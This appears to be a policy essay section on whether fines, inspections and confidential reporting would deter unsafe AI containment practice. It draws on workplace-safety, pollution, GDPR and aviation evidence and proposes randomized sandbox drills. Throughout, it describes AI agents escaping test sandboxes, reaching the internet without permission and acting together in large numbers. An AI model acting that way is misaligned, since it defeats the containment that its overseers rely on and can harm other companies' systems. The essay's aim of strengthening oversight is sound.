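Mendeloff and Gray suggest that an inspection may work by drawing managers' attention to safety. Some findings from Pennsylvania fit this idea, because penalties there also reduced types of injury that no safety standard covered. An AI inspection could likewise draw attention to mistakes that nobody has noticed. Anthropic and Meta did not know that their test machines were online, and would presumably have disconnected them if an inspector had told them, even without a fine. OpenAI's staff already knew about the June alarm, so an inspection would have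 helped only if the inspector had judged the alarm differently.

Tompa's review also found moderate evidence that new workplace safety laws had no effect on injuries, although many of these laws made only small changes to systems that were already strict. But it found strong evidence that smoking bans reduced people's exposure to smoke. Tompa thinks this may be because the bans were clear and anyone could see whether a workplace complied. A ban on outside connections in dangerous tests would share that advantage.

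### When other companies hear about a fine

A penalty can also influence companies the regulator never visits. In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever it fined a workplace at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health (2020). In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared cases just above that threshold with cases just below it, where the violations were about as serious but brought no press release. After a release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement in compliance.

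Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. The American Economic Association notes that the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken this effect. News of a fine would reach every frontier developer, and their engineers can easily find other jobs. But these companies already receive heavy publicity after an escape. Publicizing a fine would probably add the most deterrence when a regulator found a dangerous sandbox before anything had escaped from it.

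Fines for water pollution have had a similar effect on neighbouring plants. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut the rate of violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined. Managers apparently concluded that the regulator was tougher than they had thought, which in Becker's model raises the expected chance of punishment. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

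The reduction is small in absolute terms because violations were already rare. About 98% of mills complied with the limit on suspended solids, so cutting violations by two-thirds would bring roughly one more mill in 75 into compliance.

In *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the research and found that enforcement significantly reduces emissions as well as violations. The effect on emissions matters because companies could in theory reduce recorded violations without polluting less. Some plants that were already below the legal limit cut their pollution further, because discharges vary from day to day and a wider margin makes an accidental breach less likely.

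Fines are only part of environmental enforcement, however. In 2011, enforcement by the US Environmental Protection Agency led to $168 million in fines and required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*. Orders to install equipment may therefore account for much of the improvement. An AI regulator would likewise want the power to order a developer to rebuild a faulty sandbox, as well as to fine the developer for it.

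The effect on neighbours is probably the finding most relevant to AI. Developers do not yet know how strictly regulators will enforce the new laws, so they would learn a lot from the first fine for a containment breach, and would draw a different lesson if the regulator lost in court. Enforcement can also move bad practice elsewhere. Schubert and colleagues cite evidence that companies caught breaking rules in one American state later broke fewer there and more in other states. AI developers could likewise move risky tests abroad.

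### Data-protection fines on technology companies

The closest precedent involving large technology companies is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. By 10 January 2026, European regulators had imposed €7.1 billion in fines, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026). Ireland imposed more than half of this, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there.

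Ireland's Data Protection Commission has collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, of the roughly €4.04 billion in fines it lists. A single €17 million fine on Meta makes up most of the amount collected. An Irish fine does not become payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. WhatsApp's €225 million fine from August 2021 was still under appeal in April 2026. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports that the commission had collected €125,000 of the more than €530 million it imposed in 2025 by January 2026.

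The companies may eventually have to pay, but delay makes a fine cheaper. If a company earns 10% a year on its money (an invented figure), paying a fine five years late costs it only about 62% of the original amount. A containment law could reduce this advantage by charging interest or requiring a deposit during an appeal. It could also require the developer to fix the sandbox immediately, since the public gains nothing from waiting for the court.

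Research on the GDPR's effects mostly concerns the law as a whole. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) counted the trackers recording visitors' activity on 294 publishers' websites over 32 months. Tracking increased everywhere, but less among publishers subject to the GDPR. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers* (2022) found that tracking on European news and media sites fell at first but rebounded after several months. An improvement soon after a new AI law takes effect might also be temporary.

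There is very little good evidence on the effects of GDPR fines themselves. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) shows that research on the fines mostly compares or tries to predict their size. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examined France's €50 million fine against Google in January 2019. A decline in website visits deepened around that time, but the study cannot separate the effect of the fine from a trend that had already begun. Fewer visits would also be weak evidence that companies were treating data more lawfully.

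A comparison between countries gives some evidence that strict enforcement reduces online tracking. Like Germany and Spain, Brazil, India and several other countries require websites to ask permission before tracking people. But Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports that tracking in those other countries is closer to the level in countries without such a requirement than to that in Germany and Spain. The study rated only Germany and Spain as strict enforcers, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

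### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also make behaviour worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied late pick-ups at ten Israeli day-care centres. They recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then had six of the centres charge parents 10 shekels per child for arriving more than 10 minutes late. Lateness at those centres increased significantly and did not fall when the fine ended after 12 weeks.

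Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and many probably felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. The fine also made lateness look like a service they could buy. Removing it did not restore the old feeling of obligation.

How a fine is designed and introduced seems to matter. Lateness declined in a French city that later fined parents for being late. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and explained the burden on staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a family as a last resort.

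A fine may weaken the guilt that employees might otherwise feel about breaking a safety rule. An engineer who wants to delay a launch because the sandbox is unsafe may find it harder to persuade colleagues once a lawyer has pointed out that the maximum fine is $1 million. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), which discusses privacy fines, quotes the warning that "when compliance becomes a matter of risk management, non-compliance becomes an option."

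The workplace studies suggest that small fines on companies are usually useless rather than harmful. The larger danger for AI is that a small, predictable fine could replace developers' fear of something worse, such as the American government's June 2026 action to have Anthropic's Fable model withdrawn without any published standard. A developer might be relieved to learn that an unsafe test would bring only a modest fine. A law could prevent this by raising the fine for each repeated breach and allowing the regulator to stop the tests, much as the French city could exclude a family.

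### Aviation's protection for people who report mistakes

Aviation regulators waive some penalties in exchange for information. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

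Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of such mistakes for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. If the FAA discovers a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but a pilot who reported it to NASA within 10 days normally avoids a fine or suspension.

The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct showing that the person is unfit for the job. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Airlines have a separate programme under which the FAA waives the fine for an inadvertent violation. The airline must report the violation before the FAA finds out, stop it immediately and prevent it from happening again.

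In return, NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many about dangers that never caused an accident and that an inspector would never have seen. The number of reports cannot show how common a mistake is, because reporting is voluntary. Nobody has run an experiment to measure how many crashes the programme has prevented.

A similar reporting system for AI could have helped in May 2026, when OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A prompt report might have led AISI to reconsider its own tests before July. Under aviation's rules, Anthropic's mistaken internet connection would probably have qualified for protection if nobody had been harmed. OpenAI's decision to continue after the June alarm is harder to classify, because it was deliberate but the staff honestly misjudged the danger. An escape that damaged another company's systems would probably count as an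 accident and receive no protection.

Confidential reporting would work badly for AI. A pilot's report is hard to trace because thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake, but a report describing tens of thousands of agents working together would immediately identify one of a few companies. Developers would therefore need a firm promise about penalties, and the regulator would have to share the lesson without the details that revealed its source.

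### Six developers instead of 13,000 workplaces

Even if fines reduced AI incidents as much as inspections reduce injuries, nobody could detect the effect for years. A study with two equal groups would need roughly 3,500 independent incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% reduction. A study of 80 incidents, about the number of times California says OpenAI lost control of its agents, could reliably detect a reduction only if fines cut incidents by about half. AI incidents are also not independent, because hundreds of agents can take part in the same escape.

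The worst harms are rarer still. A regulator could fine developers for a decade, see no catastrophe, and still not know whether the fines had prevented one. Workplace researchers can partly avoid this problem because cuts and broken bones are common, but they also know much less about rare disasters. There is also no long record of AI developers' violations, so researchers cannot check, as Levine and colleagues did, whether two groups had similar trends before the penalties began.

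Choosing a good comparison group would be difficult too. Frontier developers differ greatly in size and methods, and news of a fine on one would reach the rest at once. If the others then became more careful, as the mills Shimshack and Ward studied did, comparing them with the fined developer would hide much of the fine's benefit.

### Testing fines with unannounced drills

A regulator could get useful evidence within a few years by studying individual test environments, or sandboxes, instead of whole companies. Each developer would register its sandboxes, and the regulator would randomly choose which became subject to fines in the first year and which in the second. Before a sandbox became subject to fines, a failure there would bring only an order to fix the problem. Inspectors who did not know which group a sandbox belonged to would run the same unannounced alarm drills in both groups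 and look for credentials that should have expired.

Suppose 30% of sandboxes failed a drill without fines and only 15% failed with them (both figures are invented). If the results were independent, about 120 sandboxes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would need more than that, because one company's sandboxes share staff and software. Where possible, the regulator should also draw lots to decide which whole engineering teams face fines, rather than which sandboxes do. Otherwise, a team that fixed one sandbox to avoid a fine might fix them all, and the fines would appear to have had no effect.

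Developers could object that two of them might commit the same breach and only one would pay a fine. Drawing lots for the starting date makes the difference easier to defend, since every sandbox would be subject to fines by the second year. Regulators have accepted similar experiments before, including the random assignment of pollution auditors in Gujarat. New York's AI office could help run the drills after its law takes effect in January 2027, but legislators would probably have to authorise the drills and the staggered fines first.

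If they refused, the regulator could keep the fine the same for everyone and vary the chance of a drill. It could tell some teams, chosen at random, to expect a drill every month and others to expect one a year. Inspectors would then make one extra unannounced visit to every team at the end of the year and compare the two groups' results. This would test more frequent checks rather than larger fines, but it would be much easier to arrange because regulators already decide whom to inspect and how often.
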